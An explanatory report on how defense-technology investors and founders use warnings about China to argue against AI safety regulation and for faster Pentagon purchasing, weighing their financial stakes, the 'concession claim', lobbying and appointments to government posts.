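# How defense-technology investors' warnings about rivals shape arguments over AI regulation

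## What is defense-tech venture capital, and why does it have a stake in AI rules?

"Defense tech" usually refers to newer companies, most of them backed by venture capital, that sell software, drones, weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) to armed forces. The term distinguishes them from older contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. In recent years, their founders and investors have also joined the debate over how governments should regulate AI. They argue, roughly, that the United States is in a technological race with China, that rules slow down whoever obeys them, and that a country that restrains its own AI developers therefore helps its rival. How they earn their money has a lot to do with why they make this argument so often, though it doesn't settle whether the argument is true.

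### How a venture fund makes money

Venture capital firms pool money from pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals to buy shares in young companies. Schwarz (2025) describes the usual terms in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*. The fund's managers charge 2 to 3 percent of the portfolio's value each year and keep 20 to 30 percent of the gains. They aim to sell each holding within ten to twelve years, on the stock market or to a larger company. Most holdings fail or do poorly, and about 6 percent of deals produce about 60 percent of the returns.

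Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Ten go bankrupt, nine just return the stake, and the managers want to hand back three times the original $100 million. The twentieth company then has to return $255 million, which is 51 times what the fund paid. A sound business that grows 8 percent a year is no use to such a fund because it can't produce a return that large. Investors therefore concentrate their money in the few companies that might. In 2025, 0.05 percent of venture deals, or one in two thousand, accounted for half the value of all deals, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a joint count by a data company and the investors' trade association.

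Startups go back to investors every 12 to 18 months and need to show a higher valuation each time. That valuation depends on expected growth, often well before the company makes a profit. Schwarz, a critic of the industry, concludes that investors have a strong reason to change a market's rules when those rules do not allow such growth. The same thing happens outside the weapons industry, as when ride-hailing companies pushed to change taxi licensing rules.

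### A market with one main buyer

In practice, missiles and combat drones have one American customer, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. A drone maker's sales depend on the defense budget, and Congress tends to vote for more spending when it sees more danger.

In the fall of 1993, after the Cold War had ended, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry invited about two dozen contractor executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to prepare for defense spending to stay low, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced the number of contractors from more than 75 to five, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. Silicon Valley founders still call the dinner "the Last Supper", and some date the military's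 split from commercial technology to it.

Two later changes made it easier for startups to sell to the Pentagon. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up what became the Defense Innovation Unit, an office near Google's headquarters meant to sign contracts with technology firms in months. Its staff relied on "other transactions", agreements exempt from most standard contracting rules. Until then these had mostly paid for research and prototypes, which left startups with a working prototype but no real order, a gap the trade calls the valley of death. The defense act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production under the same kind of agreement, without another round of competition. The department made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Obama, encouraged some of them but told the Bulletin of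 the Atomic Scientists that they carry a risk of corruption and badly written contracts.

Turning a Pentagon prototype into a production order is still hard. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) notes that government auditors reviewed 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit made between 2016 and 2023, and found that 14 percent had led to production. Among prototypes that companies had finished, the share was 51 percent, which is a fairer test of the method. The paper also compares the more than $118 billion raised by the hundred leading startups on one industry group's list with the $4.3 billion in awards they won in 2025, about 1 percent of what the Pentagon commits to contracts in a year. That gap explains much of the industry's impatience. Some of these companies also have civilian customers, so the comparison overstates their dependence on the Pentagon, but investors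 are plainly paying for orders that the government has not yet placed.

Time is the other difficulty. According to the Government Accountability Office, the average major weapons program now takes more than 12 years to deliver anything, so a fund that invested at the start would be due to close before the product arrived. *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a November 2026 stage appearance by Tyler Sweatt, who runs the military software company Second Front Systems, in which both difficulties came up. Sweatt warned that failure to act now would be "existential in the near future". He also expected a wave of mergers among defense startups within six months, because investors wanted returns and the Pentagon had not sped up to match the investment.

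Defense-tech investors' warnings can be true even though the investors have a financial interest in being believed. Belief can also lead to that interest, since people who think a war is coming are more likely to start a drone company. Palantir, the best-known firm in the sector, began selling to intelligence agencies in the 2000s, when most of Silicon Valley wanted nothing to do with such work. But because of this financial interest, the warnings that reach the public from these investors are likely to lean toward dangers that new technology, bought quickly, could address.

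### How much money, and what the totals include

The most quoted figures come from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. By its count, venture deals in defense technology rose from $27.2 billion in 2024 to $49.1 billion in 2025, as reported in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, 269 deals totaled a record $37.9 billion, according to *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026).

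These totals cover much more than the word "defense" suggests. PitchBook includes "dual-use" companies, whose products have both civilian and military uses, even where the main market is civilian. *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025), a PitchBook report, covers companies worldwide in categories that include semiconductors, quantum computing, satellites, renewable energy and synthetic biology. This August 2025 edition put the 2024 total at $37.9 billion, well above the $27.2 billion that PitchBook gave five months later, and the 2021 total at $50.9 billion, more than the "record" of 2025. The two series are not comparable. For 2025, CB Insights counts $17.9 billion, up from $7.3 billion, and Struta (2026), using S&P Global's data, counts $29 billion, nearly triple the 2020 figure. Estimates for 2025 therefore differ by a factor of almost three, but all show steep growth.

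Some insiders think investment has grown faster than the business justifies. Early-stage defense startups have sold shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue, and Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, called the prices of mid-stage companies "completely disconnected from reality", as Garfinkle reports. These prices make sense only if military budgets for new technology grow a great deal, so investors stand to lose more if political support in Washington weakens.

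### The main actors, and others who sound like them

Five firms recur in this report. Andreessen Horowitz is a large venture firm with a fund called American Dynamism, which backs defense and industrial companies. Founders Fund is the venture firm of Peter Thiel, who also cofounded Palantir. Palantir sells software that combines and analyzes large amounts of data for armies and intelligence agencies. It was founded in 2003 and became profitable only in 2022. Anduril makes autonomous weapons and the software that runs them. Stephens, a cofounder, is also a partner at Founders Fund. Scale AI prepares the data that developers use to train AI models and sells AI services to the Pentagon. In this small group, the same person is often an investor, a founder and a commentator on policy.

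Few AI safety laws would apply directly to a company that makes drones, but defense-tech investors still have a stake in them. Defense products increasingly run on general-purpose AI models trained by other companies, so a rule that delays or limits those models also affects weapons makers. The investors also invest directly in AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz backs many whose customers are mostly civilian, and "advanced computing and software" drew $16.5 billion in the year to June 2025, more than any other part of PitchBook's defense category. These firms were already arguing for looser procurement rules, and they make nearly the same case for looser AI rules, which is that rivals will keep advancing while companies deal with paperwork.

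AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use similar language from a different position. They develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) collects what they told the White House in March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google asked for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Safety laws bind these firms directly, and they make most of their money from civilian customers. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026), a critical account of private finance in the arms industry, treats their military work as a hedge against weak profits. That hedge can only be modest, because the contracts it cites are worth up to $200 million, while the firms' commercial sales are billions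 of dollars a year. A laboratory may also want limits on what the military does with its models, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon, while a contractor whose main customer is the Pentagon has little reason to start such a dispute.

Chip makers have yet another set of interests. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, earns money from Chinese buyers when Washington allows it. In May 2025 the company expected new limits on those sales to cost it $8 billion in one quarter. A drone company loses nothing from such limits, so it and Nvidia may both cite the race with China while asking for opposite policies.

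### Three kinds of rule

Safety duties on developers are legal obligations for the companies that build AI models. They could include getting a license before training or release, having specialists try to make the model do harm ("red-teaming"), or publishing reports on risks and accidents. Complying takes staff, adds legal risk and may cause delays. The race argument is simplest here because the duties burden American firms and, if the argument is right, benefit Chinese ones.

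Chip export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries. They aim to restrict a rival's compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. Because export controls, unlike safety duties, are meant to slow the other side, a security objection to them has to be less direct. It might hold, for instance, that lost sales reduce funding for American chip research, or that Chinese engineers learn to do more with less when chips are scarce.

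A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safety training, and nobody can recall the weights. A government could restrict open-weight models by forbidding publication above some level of capability, or by allowing it only after tests. Fear of China can support either side, because published American weights help Chinese engineers, but a ban on publishing them might leave the rest of the world building on Chinese models.

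### The concession claim

The assertion underneath all this is that safety constraints on a country's own AI developers or armed forces give an advantage to its adversaries. It is convenient to call this the concession claim. People usually state it in one sentence, but it can justify dropping or weakening a rule only if four things are true together:

1. The rival does not work under similar rules.
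2. The rule slows developers, or the armed forces, enough to matter.
3. The lead is large and lasting enough to be worth protecting.
4. The security that extra speed brings is greater than the risks it adds.

The last three come from Abiri, who calls them the assumptions of low drag, a durable lead and net security benefit. The condition about the rival belongs with them because a burden that both sides carry equally gives neither an advantage. That condition is also less obvious than it sounds, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept mandatory security assessments.

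The claim requires every condition to hold, so it is weaker than its most plausible condition. Someone who gave each of the four conditions a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent would have to give the whole claim 24 percent. In practice the conditions are matters of degree and they interact. A two-week delay is trivial for a country with a three-year lead and may be serious for one with a three-week lead, though a lead that short may not be worth much. The answer can also differ from rule to rule. The concession claim could easily be false of a duty to publish a safety plan and true of a duty to wait six months for a license.

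Abiri argues that the claim fails on all three points he tests. In his account, AI abilities spread to competitors within months, well-designed rules often help an industry by reducing uncertainty, and an unregulated race gives more people, including the adversary, access to dangerous tools. Much of his evidence on the lead comes from public chatbot rankings in 2024 and early 2025, which are weak evidence about military power. He also allows that racing without regulation might be rational if even one year of superiority brought a decisive benefit, such as securing critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defense. Many who make the concession claim believe it would, so the disagreement is often more about what a country could do with a short lead than how long a lead lasts.

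## What do founders and investors say about the threat, and to whom?

Defense-tech founders and investors have written their best-known texts since 2022, and in nearly all of them they complain about rules, though not the same ones. Some want the Pentagon to buy faster, and others want governments to leave AI developers alone. More than two years passed before Andreessen Horowitz put both demands on one list.

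### The early essays: decline and slow purchasing

Andreessen Horowitz's defense and industrial practice got its thesis from *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022). Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm, wrote it in January 2022 for founders and fellow investors. She warns of American decline, citing the botched exit from Afghanistan, lost trust in schools and medicine, and a civil service that can't attract talent. Her remedy is startups that take over work the government does badly. She mentions China once, as a country that can steer its engineers into public service, and doesn't mention AI safety rules. In a launch note, the firm told readers that the same sectors offered "tremendous venture-scale opportunities".

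The firm now describes the danger differently. Its current page for the practice, a16z's *America is Building again*, refers to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China over AI, chips, minerals, ships and space. The practice still invests in much the same industries, now through a dedicated fund that a16z puts at $600 million. The firm may have been responding to events, since Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after Boyle's essay appeared, but a skeptic could say that it found a more persuasive threat to justify similar investments.

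Trae Stephens, the Anduril cofounder and Founders Fund partner, was already warning about China in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022). The title borrows Franklin Roosevelt's phrase for American weapons production in the Second World War. The article, a short version of a longer Anduril document, appeared in June 2022 on War on the Rocks, a site for officers, officials and defense analysts. Stephens claims that China wins the Pentagon's own wargames. He cites a 2018 estimate by Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, that the United States needs 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working weapon, while China needs under seven. He blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Contractors wait for detailed specifications, the government pays them for every hour even if the product fails, and nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts attract a single bidder.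 He wants companies to develop products with their own money and sell them finished, as Anduril does.

In the longer document, Anduril traced the problem to Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the early 1960s, and the budgeting system he introduced, according to an extract in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022). Its executives later took the argument to Congress. Brian Schimpf cited the document before the House Armed Services Committee (*Statement of Brian Schimpf*, 2023), and Christian Brose told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America's defense industry was falling behind its rivals (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024).

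Stephens mentions AI only as something the military has too little of, and he doesn't mention safety law. The rules he attacks govern deals between the Pentagon and its suppliers, and exist mostly to protect taxpayers from waste and fraud. AI safety laws protect people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as those a criminal might harm with a model's help. Someone could accept everything Stephens wrote and still favor strict testing of AI models.

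### Andreessen's passage on China, step by step

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, the firm's cofounder, turned to AI law in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words on a16z's website. He wrote it with officials in mind. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) quotes him telling a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The a16z blurb presents it as an answer to a moral panic that was influencing AI policy.

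Most of the essay is a rebuttal of five fears about AI. Andreessen dismisses four: that AI will kill everyone, that it will flood society with harmful content, that it will take all the jobs and that it will make inequality much worse. He accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing criminal law and AI-based defenses can deal with it. Then he comes to China, the danger he calls "probably the scariest". The argument can be set out like this:

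1. The Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a means of controlling its population. (Factual.)
2. It intends to spread that use abroad through 5G mobile networks, infrastructure loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. (Factual, though it concerns intentions.)
3. One side can win global dominance in AI, and the winner's model will displace the loser's way of life. (Factual, as a forecast.)
4. Life under the Chinese model would be much worse. (A value judgment.)
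5. This danger outweighs every other danger from AI. (Mixed: how likely each danger is depends on facts, and how bad each would be depends partly on values.)
6. Restrictions that respond to the other fears would slow the West enough to endanger its lead. (Factual, and unstated.)

Conclusion: the United States and its allies should develop AI and spread it through their economies as hard as they can.

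Few of Andreessen's American readers would dispute the value judgment in premise 4, but his argument has factual weak points. He gives no evidence for premise 6, the concession claim's assumption that rules slow developers enough to matter. Without that premise, his warning about China isn't an objection to AI safety law. He also doesn't estimate how much any particular rule would slow anyone down.

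Premise 3 fits poorly with the rest of the essay. A few paragraphs earlier, Andreessen argues that nobody could suppress AI because it is only mathematics and code, free courses teach it, and it will be everywhere "like air". If so, it is hard to see how one country could win the race. He might answer that dominance means supplying the networks and apps that other countries use, which would make the race a competition over exports. Losing that competition is a reasonable worry, but a different one from falling behind in military technology.

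Premise 5 relies on his dismissal of the first fear, where he argues that software can't have goals or want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. But being alive has little to do with having goals, since a chess program isn't alive and still reliably chooses moves that beat its opponent.

Even if all six premises are true, they support only part of Andreessen's conclusion. They count against restrictions whose disadvantages in the race outweigh the harm they prevent, but not against a rule that prevents a serious accident with little effect on the race. Andreessen doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of rules.

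A month later, Andreessen described how the argument affects its audience. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reports his comment on Joe Rogan's podcast that he could have two conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington. In one, officials wanted to damage technology companies, and the companies wanted to know how to fix that. Once somebody mentioned China, the same officials wanted American companies to win. He was candidly describing the effect of threat framing, which presents a policy question mainly as a matter of danger from a foreign rival. This doesn't show that he was being cynical, because if the danger from China is real, officials ought to think differently once they remember it. But by his account, they changed their position when somebody raised the subject, before anyone had shown that a given rule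 would help China.

### Aschenbrenner: a lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, makes the most detailed version of the race argument in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and left the company that April. He addresses people in the AI industry who he thinks ignore national security, and a government that he expects will soon recognize how much AI matters to it.

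In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost an estimated 20,000 to 50,000. He says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

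Aschenbrenner gives a reason, which Andreessen left out, why a short lead might be decisive. He argues that a one-year lead could become a lead of several decades. Few people doubt what a lead of decades can do, as the Gulf War showed. But the step from one year to several decades depends entirely on the forecast that AI will do research at enormous speed, and on the assumption that armies could build and field the results just as quickly. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down but thinks they wouldn't change the outcome.

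His view of safety is close to the opposite of Andreessen's. He expects that developers may have to stop for something like six months at a critical moment, or divert much of their compute to safety research. A country two years ahead can do that and still be ahead, but one two months ahead probably won't do it. So he wants a large lead partly to allow time for caution. He considers an early treaty with China fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break it. His main demand is that AI laboratories guard their secrets much better, since China could otherwise steal the algorithms or the finished models. This would place a heavy burden on American developers. He also warns of "unreasonable regulation and delay", but he considers some delay to be good caution.

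Aschenbrenner also acquired a financial stake. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, and a course page at Aalborg University later put the fund at over $1.5 billion. The fund gains if other investors come to believe AI will advance as fast as he predicts. It has no obvious stake in weaker safety laws, and he doesn't call for them in his text.

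### The Little Tech Agenda puts the demands together

In July 2024, while their firm was opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz published a political program called *The Little Tech Agenda*. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to large incumbents. They argue that bad government policy is now the biggest threat to startups, and say their firm will support or oppose politicians accordingly (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024).

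Their complaints include regulators who are about to treat AI as harshly as they treated cryptocurrency, a Pentagon that favors big contractors over startups, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. They want, among other things, new companies to rebuild the defense industry around AI and a government program to help American technology firms succeed "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU".

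These items share a theory of national power in which technology drives the economy, the economy pays for the military, and the military protects both. Startups are at the forefront of technology, so whatever hurts them eventually weakens the military. By this reasoning, an AI safety rule and a slow purchasing process pose the same problem because both hurt startups.

The theory that costs to startups weaken national security is too broad. It applies equally to cryptocurrency enforcement, merger policy and capital gains tax, all of which Andreessen and Horowitz list. Every cost to a startup may slightly weaken national security, but the theory doesn't show by how much or what the country gets in return. The founders' target also differs from that of most AI safety proposals. They object to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, and an exemption for small developers would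 answer much of that objection.

In its later recommendations for the federal AI Action Plan, a16z argued more directly that the United States risks "surrendering America's leadership position" to other countries, particularly China, unless the rules let small firms compete.

### Palantir's executives: emergency, deterrence and duty

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published *The Defense Reformation* in October 2024 on a website whose name and format allude to Martin Luther's theses. Glickman's critical essay *The War Over Defense Tech* (2025) quotes Sankar's opening claim that the nation is in an "undeclared state of emergency". Sankar then lists Chinese escalation in the South China Sea, Iranian attacks on American bases, the October 7 attacks on Israel and the casualties in Ukraine. Palantir presented the document as a plan for restoring the capacity to build ships,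 munitions and aircraft in large quantities.

Sankar sees the problem as economic, with the Pentagon as the only buyer. Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) describes him as calling its purchasing system communist. Sankar (2025) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that before the Berlin Wall fell, only 6 percent of defense spending went to specialist contractors. The rest went to companies that also had civilian businesses, such as Chrysler, which made both cars and missiles. He wants to bring back that mix and increase competition inside the Pentagon. He does not target AI safety law in his eighteen theses, which are about purchasing.

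Palantir's CTO published his book *Mobilize* in March 2026. He told reporters that the United States has "lost deterrence", meaning that rivals no longer expect it to win. In the same conversation, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026), he said it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon. This comes closer to AI rules than anything in his theses, but it concerns limits that companies set for themselves, not legal limits.

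Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, writes for a wider public. Schwarz discusses two of his newspaper essays. In 2023 Karp compared the arrival of AI weapons to the making of the atomic bomb, and in 2024 he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska wrote that such weapons would eclipse the bomb. Their later book, *The Technological Republic* (2025), is partly a complaint about Silicon Valley's culture. They argue that its engineers spent their talent on advertising and photo-sharing apps and owe the country help with its defense. On AI weapons, they make a form of the concession claim. They argue that rivals will not stop to debate whether to build such weapons, so the only open question is who will. This is an argument against refusing to build weapons, and it has little bearing on whether the developer of a general-purpose model should have to test it before release.

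In 2023 Karp spoke at an international summit where governments had gathered to discuss principles for the responsible military use of AI. According to Schwarz in *Unicorns for Uniforms*, his core message was that governments should spend more on software immediately and that Europe should open its doors to Palantir.

### What companies tell their investors

In a fundraising document, the same danger is a reason to expect sales. Anduril raised $1.48 billion in December 2022, $1.5 billion in August 2024 and $2.5 billion in June 2025, and has since raised another $5 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital. Over those rounds its valuation rose from $8.5 billion to $61 billion, according to Sacra, a company-data site. With the 2024 round Anduril issued a new document, *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*. TWZ's *“Hyperscale” Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril*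 describes the factory announced in that document, which would make drone aircraft and underwater vehicles in huge numbers. Anduril would use the new money to build it, in preparation for a war with a major power that uses up weapons faster than America can make them.

Palmer Luckey, another Anduril cofounder, has described the first slide of the company's pitch to investors. As Schwarz quotes it, the slide promised that Anduril would rescue Western civilization by saving taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the company earned tens of billions. The slide openly combined a patriotic claim with a commercial one. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, similarly ties Anduril's prospects to American alarm about the country's military position, which it says has created "a massive tailwind" for the industry, with a Pentagon budget of $850 billion in 2025 that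 may reach $1.5 trillion in 2027.

Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, had raised $200 million at a valuation of $2.7 billion when Schwarz wrote about it. One of its founders, Brandon Tseng, had compared China to Netflix and the American military to Blockbuster, the video-rental chain that Netflix drove out of business. The comparison suits a startup because it presents the danger as slowness in adopting new technology, the one problem a startup is sure to be able to address, rather than as a shortage of shipyards or sailors.

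Neither company needs weaker AI safety law to sell drones. Reflection AI, however, develops open-weight models, so rules on training or publishing frontier models would apply to it directly. When it raised $2 billion in October 2025, it presented itself as an American answer to Chinese open-weight models. It can cite that competition both to attract investors and to argue against regulation.

### The critics: growth, norms and profit

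Elke Schwarz, the political theorist cited earlier on venture funds' need for fast growth, makes the most developed criticism. She argues that this need also changes how armed forces think. Startups have to persuade customers that something is missing, and in the military market that is readiness for a coming war. The war only has to stay plausible for long enough, because investors may have sold their shares before anyone finds out whether it will happen. She also counts 604 mentions of China in the 2021 report of a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had investments in military technology.

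Schwarz then points to signs that the Pentagon has taken on its suppliers' habits. A 2022 guidebook on prototypes recommends failing fast and cheaply. The Replicator program aimed to buy thousands of small autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, a schedule that suits a venture fund. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, told an Andreessen Horowitz event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", with the law and the Constitution as the exceptions. Schwarz worries that a tolerance for error that does little harm in a music app kills people in the line of fire when the product is a weapon. Faster contracts also come with less oversight. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (2026), Schwarz goes further and suggests that investors who depend on conflict for their returns become a source of instability themselves.

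The vocabulary has changed and oversight has been reduced, but it is harder to show that investors caused either change. Ukraine has been losing and replacing drones at a rate that would push any army toward cheap equipment and short schedules, and Pentagon officials presented Replicator as a response to the size of China's forces. An officer could come to favor speed from watching the war alone. Schwarz's evidence is consistent with both investor influence and these military pressures, and both probably played a part.

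The anthropologist Roberto González writes in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* that large technology companies, venture capital and private equity firms share in defense contracts worth billions of dollars, though conventional weapons still take much of the Pentagon's budget. Drawing on his research, Schwarz adds that older contractors, among them Lockheed Martin, have set up their own venture funds, and that the Pentagon has created an Office of Strategic Capital to connect defense startups with private investors. The division between nimble newcomers and slow incumbents, on which Stephens and Sankar rely, is therefore less clear than they suggest, because the same companies increasingly profit on both sides of it.

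Other critics come close to treating investors' financial interest as proof that their arguments are wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* contends that Andreessen Horowitz opposes a strong consumer protection agency because enforcement would hurt the companies the firm owns. That may well explain why the firm wrote the agenda, but it doesn't show whether the agency's rules are good.

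### What a speaker's interest can and can't settle

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that reform movements contain both sincere believers and people who stand to profit, whom he calls Baptists and Bootleggers after the supporters of Prohibition. He argued that it isn't enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives", because their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He then spent several paragraphs on the motives of AI safety researchers, who he said "are paid to be doomers". His firm owns shares in the companies that regulation would affect, so he is a Bootlegger by the same test, but neither side's financial interests show that its claims are false.

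A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker profits from alarm. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some threat is serious. A disinterested expert would warn of it 95 percent of the time if it were serious and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 83 percent. An investor who profits from alarm might warn 95 percent of the time if the threat were serious and 85 percent if it weren't, so the investor's warning should raise the estimate only to about 53 percent. That is very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the threat less likely to be serious. To learn more, the listener needs evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker.

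There is plenty of evidence of the military danger. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Schwarz, who objects to investors' profiting from the war, grants that Ukrainian soldiers need a steady flow of weapons technology and funding to survive. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The Wall Street Journal's *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, a commentary on Sankar, gives some of the figures behind his alarm. Ukraine has used more artillery shells in two months than the United States produces in a year, and American antiship missiles might run out on the eighth day of a war over Taiwan. Anyone can check such numbers without trusting Palantir. Stephens's claim about wargames is weaker evidence, because a game's outcome depends on its assumptions, and outsiders can't inspect those when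 the game is secret.

Schwarz replies that China spends much less on its military than the United States does, and that talk of a "China threat" drowns out researchers with more moderate views. The spending gap is real, but it is a limited measure of the threat because American forces are spread around the world while China could concentrate its forces on Taiwan, and because wages and ships cost less in China.

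If the shortages are as bad as Sankar thinks, the Pentagon should order more shells and missiles and pay for them sooner. That supports what Stephens and Sankar asked for, but not Andreessen's objection to AI safety rules, because no rule about testing language models is delaying artillery production.

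## How does the argument reach lawmakers and voters?

Essays and podcasts reach people who choose to read or listen. Companies and investors also hire lobbyists, donate to campaigns, take government posts and buy advertising. American law requires them to report much of that spending, which makes rough estimates possible. The money supports competing positions because AI companies disagree about regulation.

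### Lobbying and donations

The closest figures for defense tech come from a 2026 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists analysis of nine AI companies with Pentagon business. Over a decade, their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million. Between 2022 and 2024, donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent.

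Each of the nine companies had recently won an award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or owned a large stake in a company that had. Together they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. Choosing companies this way makes growth in lobbying and donations almost certain. The group excludes companies that lobbied hard and won nothing, and some AI companies with Pentagon contracts, such as Anthropic and xAI, didn't exist ten years ago. Donations also tend to rise in a presidential election year such as 2024. The figures are good evidence that successful AI contractors now lobby, but not that lobbying made them successful.

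Older contractors spend far more on lobbying than the nine AI companies. Six of them spent about $21.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *$1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Benefits Top Contractors*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Without the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, the five largest spent about $19 million, more than double the AI companies' latest figure. The comparison isn't exact because POGO counts lobbying on every subject and the Bulletin counts only defense, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

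Matt Vallone, a defense consultant and former congressional aide whom POGO quotes, expects budget fights to favor programs with running production lines, workers who vote in a lawmaker's district, and long-standing relationships. A startup with a prototype and a few hundred engineers in California has little of that. This may be one reason newer companies talk so much about the threat from China, since they can't yet point to jobs in many lawmakers' districts.

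Founders also give personally. Military Times (2026), drawing on a report by the news site NOTUS, lists $7,000 from Anduril's Brian Schimpf to Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, and $7,000 from Palmer Luckey to Mike Rogers, its Republican chair. Smith and Rogers sponsored the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up Pentagon purchasing, which Anduril has asked for since its first manifesto. But Smith received nearly $130,000 from the defense industry that quarter and Rogers $68,000, and much of that money came from other kinds of companies. Older contractors complain about slow purchasing too, and a committee leader would probably attract such donations whatever he sponsored. Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, a policy institute, is more worried about the bill's effect, and points out that the Pentagon's inspector general has repeatedly caught contractors overcharging.

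OpenAI increased its federal lobbying on AI policy in general by nearly 70 percent in 2025, to nearly $3 million, and Anthropic increased its by more than 330 percent, to $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Andreessen Horowitz also raised its lobbying budget that year, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Total spending on AI lobbying is a poor measure of the pressure against regulation, because Anthropic also pays for a campaign for stronger safeguards.

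### Investors and company veterans in government

Some people who make the race argument have held official roles that let them act on it. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, praised "other transactions", the Pentagon's fast-track agreements, before a House committee in 2018. He recommended them again in 2019 as chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. He then pushed for more military spending on AI and faster adoption while serving on the national commission on AI. Critics objected that his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, was investing in AI startups at the same time.

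The second Trump administration has gone further. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists these appointments, among others:

- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in defense tech, became the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and later co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.
- Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, cofounded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors.
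- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI.
- Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, came from Anduril.

The Army has sworn Palantir's Shyam Sankar and three other technology executives into its "Executive Innovation Corps". In summer 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 people to its Defense Policy Board, including Marc Andreessen, the defense-tech investor Blake Masters and Palantir's Theo Wold.

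These positions carry very different amounts of power. A board member gives advice that officials can ignore, while a deputy defense secretary helps run the department that signs the contracts. Sacks directly influenced an executive order on AI that Trump signed in 2026, which asked companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for 30 days before release. According to the Bulletin, Sacks changed the order and approved it, and the result was softer than an earlier version the White House had floated. This is a clearer case of influence than any donation described above, but it doesn't show that he acted to benefit his investments. He had long argued in public for light regulation and may have acted on that belief.

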